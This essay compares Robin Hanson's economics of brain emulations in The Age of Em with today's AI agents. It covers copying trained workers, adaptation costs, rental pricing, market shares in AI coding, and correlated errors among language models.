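In *Book Review* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander warmly recommends *The Age of Em* but doubts Hanson's view that brain emulation will arrive before human-level AI. He objects that Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. For AI, Hanson preferred informal conversations with experts to published surveys, in which researchers generally expected human-level systems within fifty years. For brain emulation, he cited a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientists.

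Hanson also argued that more research money would not speed up AI very much. Alexander checked the supporting citation, which was a study of government funding and crop productivity. He added that engineers usually build a working technology before they understand the biological version. They made cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. In 2016, researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons.

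Hanson doesn't answer these points in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*. He mostly defends the value of lives focused on work, and treats the likelihood of ems as a side topic on which he claims less expertise. So far, Alexander seems to have been right about which technology would advance faster.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems could find work even alongside good software. New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely, as asphalt has replaced gravel on busy roads. But wood is still common long after steel arrived, because both materials come in many forms and have many uses. Mental work is at least as varied, so Hanson expects computers to take it over gradually, through many specialized tools. He calls it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats everything else at nearly all mental tasks.

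He also thinks that brains integrate their abilities unusually well, whereas programmers build ordinary software from separate modules that go out of date faster. For these reasons, he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide to the future from 5 percent to 80 percent, though Alexander quotes the original figure as 10 percent. Hanson thinks the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only a tenth of world income soon after they appeared.

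His forecast about software has held up better in some ways than in others. No single team has taken a decisive lead, since several companies sell capable models and improve them over a series of releases. But these models are general tools rather than narrow ones. Anthropic's Economic Index report finds Claude proficient in large parts of jobs as different as data entry and database architecture. Progress has also been fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether models can reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

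The further AI has progressed when ems arrive, the shorter the em era would be. In a post on research progress, Hanson supposes that ordinary AI would need three more centuries at today's rate of economic growth, or about twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. In an economy that doubled monthly, these would take ten months, but fast ems would experience at least ten centuries. By the same arithmetic, if ems arrived when AI was nine-tenths of the way there, two doublings would remain, which fast ems would experience as about two centuries. If AI could already do every job as cheaply as ems, the em economy in the book would never begin.

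### Training once and copying many times

Hanson's reasoning that trained workers can be copied carries over almost unchanged to AI agents, which are running copies of a model that use tools to carry out tasks. A company that wants another thousand agents needs more computers, but it doesn't have to train another thousand workers. Reuters reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

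The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a whole company built this way in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. In his example, Google runs a million AI software engineers with the skills and judgment of its best people. Because Google can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it can afford to give them far more expertise than any human employee has. It can also copy a small team that has worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand different projects.

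Both ideas closely resemble Hanson's, but Patel doesn't mention Hanson and says the essay is not about emulations. He is only 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. One commenter on Hanson's post about software does make the connection. The commenter doubts that ems will happen but often thinks about their economics when imagining abundant language models.

An hour of experience costs about the same for any em, but an AI model in Patel's firm can use far more computing on some decisions than on others. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, which could simulate years of market developments before making an acquisition. The most expensive job in the company would then be a niche with one worker, and the expense would come from hardware rather than training.

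### Cheaper adaptation

Em minds are opaque, but developers can do much more with an AI model than copy it. They can fine-tune it by training it further on examples from a particular job, or distill it by training another model, usually a smaller one, on its outputs. They can also connect it to tools and to a customer's documents.

Most of a model's training is therefore useful for many jobs at once, and only the adaptation is specific to one. The break-even price of a working copy, over the same period as an em's career in Hanson's wage rule, becomes roughly

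*p* = *H* + *G*/*M* + *t*/*N*

Here *H* is again hardware cost. *G* is the cost of general training, which *M* copies share across all jobs, and *t* is the cost of adapting the model to one job, which the *N* copies in that job share.

Suppose *H* is 100 and 10 million copies share a general training cost of 1 million. Each copy then has to earn 0.1 to cover its share. If adaptation costs 0.5 and the ten workers in a niche split it, each has to earn another 0.05. The total is 100.15 per worker, compared with 105 for the em specialists in the earlier example.

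Cheap adaptation also makes it easier for a better model to displace an incumbent. An em clan with a 2 percent advantage had to fill more than 25 positions to recover a retraining cost of 50. If adaptation costs 0.5, the threshold falls to a quarter of a position, so the better model should win even a job with a single worker. This will probably lead to many specialized versions of a few general models.

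Some niches would still be hard to enter. Patel points out that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or someday copy workers just as skilled, and still lack the driving data behind Tesla's self-driving software. But such data protects the firm that owns it whichever model the firm uses, since Tesla could give the same data to a better model the next year.

Patel expects distilled copies to specialize mainly in skills, which take up a lot of a model's capacity. Facts take up so little that a plumbing model might as well include some physics. He also imagines a central model trained on everything its specialized copies encounter. If that worked, knowledge gained in one niche would soon be available everywhere, and local experience would protect incumbents less than it would among ems, who could not pool their knowledge this way.

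Alexander doubts that em minds would stay as human as Hanson expects. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to chosen parts of the brain without harming a body, and might control a worker's sense of reward. Researchers could try a change on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that went wrong. Alexander expects this to produce workers that are "effectively inhuman".

Hanson replies that many human habits make people productive. Breaks help even motivated workers, and a wandering mind can notice problems that a focused one would miss. He therefore expects employers to repair and adapt these habits instead of removing them. This is a good argument against crude changes but a less convincing one against a long search with thousands of identical test subjects. A commenter under the reply notes that an em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing could take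 over an industry. The more such a search succeeded, the more ems would resemble AI models, and the less protection their niches would have.

### Rental prices instead of wages

An AI model's copies have no clan to bargain for them. The developer owns the model, sets the rental price that customers pay and keeps the revenue, as an owner would with the docile ems that Caplan predicts. Copies can't undercut one another because none can offer its work separately.

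A developer still has to cover its computing and a share of its training costs, but competition determines how much more it can charge. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson forecasts low wages on the assumption that ems have not organized to avoid competing. A few large developers could charge more, especially for a model that nobody else can match. Competition from rival developers, and from models that anyone can download and run, limits what they can charge.

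Distillation limits them too. Quartz reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accuse Chinese developers of training models on their outputs without permission, a practice that can reproduce a model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The companies have not released evidence of how much of China's progress came from this. An em pirate would have to steal a copy of a mind, but a rival developer may need only the answers a model gives to customers. Anthropic has responded partly by building Claude Fable 5 not to answer prompts about distillation, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

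Human wages depend on how closely AI substitutes for people. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that if machines were very unlike humans, people would still be better at many jobs. Ems are so similar to humans that an em that was better than people at some jobs would probably be better at nearly all jobs. Today's AI models seem to fall in between. When a model can do an entire job as well as a person, the person can't charge much more than the model's rental price for the same output.

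When a model can do only part of a job, the rest may become more valuable. At Anthropic, Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the benefit of speeding up the others. If review takes a fifth of the total time, even instant coding makes the whole process only five times as fast. Good reviewers might earn more until models can review code too. In an earlier paper on machine intelligence, Hanson predicts a similar rise and fall in human wages.

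### Market shares and prices

Programming is probably the closest thing to a mass market for AI labor. In the second quarter of 2026, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) credited Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with 54 percent of enterprise coding, presumably meaning business use of AI for coding. The Next Web reports that the tool produces 4.5 percent of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits a week. The two percentages are compatible because the GitHub figure includes code that people write without AI.

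A leader with about half of the market for an occupation fits Hanson's expectation that a few clans would dominate each one. But Hanson thought a lead of about 3 percent could win a clan most of a market, and the leader here was further ahead than that on at least one programming test. PitchBook reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, about 18 percent more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved 58.6 percent. Test scores are a poor measure of productivity, and customers may have been slow to switch or have disliked the price. Still, the figures suggest that a better worker doesn't automatically take the whole market, even when copies are cheap.

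Leads also don't last long. Newer models have since replaced both of these, so developers may have only months to recover a model's cost, while an em clan might have several careers.

There is less evidence on niches. The Economic Index report estimates how much of each occupation Claude can perform by weighting tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. One general model can do much of both data entry and database architecture, which suggests that many jobs don't need a separate kind of AI worker. But the coding tool company Cursor has its own model, Composer 2.5, so general models have not displaced every alternative even in coding, the largest market. A proper test would compare different models' market shares across hundreds of large and small jobs, along with the cost of adapting a model to each job.

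Prices vary even within one company. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, its previous flagship. Claude Mythos 5 costs the same as Fable 5, and both cost about half as much as the earlier preview version. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of its restrictions, such as those on security and biology, so one expensive training run serves two markets.

If prices were close to hardware cost, price differences between models would mostly reflect how much computing each model used. Outsiders can't check whether prices are that close without knowing the developers' costs. Customers also generally pay for the amount of text a model processes, so a model with a higher rate might cost less per job if it needed fewer attempts.

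Market data from 2026 is a weak guide to em niches because AI models are cheap to adapt, while the high cost of retraining protects em niches. If a few AI models came to dominate every small market, that would be consistent with Hanson's account of ems, because the retraining cost that sustains variety in his account would be missing.

### Shared errors

Having many models doesn't guarantee much variety, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they chose the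 same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at random.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same ones more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more than other pairs, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models may therefore reduce the variety among them.

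Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to screen job applicants. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20 percent got none. Part of this difference is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should fail everywhere. But when one model underrates an applicant, the others are more likely to do so too.

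*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the same problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed the result. In earlier research on other questions, correlations among human forecasters were typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

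These correlations determine how much an employer gains by asking several workers. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the error variance of their average forecast is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster. Averaging therefore reduces the typical error by about 8 percent for three models with a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 32 percent for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

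Variety can even make a worse worker worth hiring. A second forecaster improves the best weighted average as long as its typical error is less than 1/*ρ* times that of the first. At a correlation *ρ* of 0.77, its errors can be up to 1.3 times as large, and at 0.2, up to five times. This gives employers a reason, separate from training costs, to hire from more than one clan in both mass and niche markets. Variety only helps in this way with work such as forecasting or checking, where someone can combine several answers.

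Ems might benefit more than AI models do from second opinions by a different kind of worker. Developers train their models on much of the same text, whereas em clans would descend from people who had lived separate lives. Two clans' errors might therefore differ about as much as two people's do today, at least until the clans had spent a long time in the same em culture. New copies within a clan would share nearly all their blind spots. An em employer who wanted a second opinion would do better to ask another clan, even a somewhat less able one, than to make another copy of its best worker.
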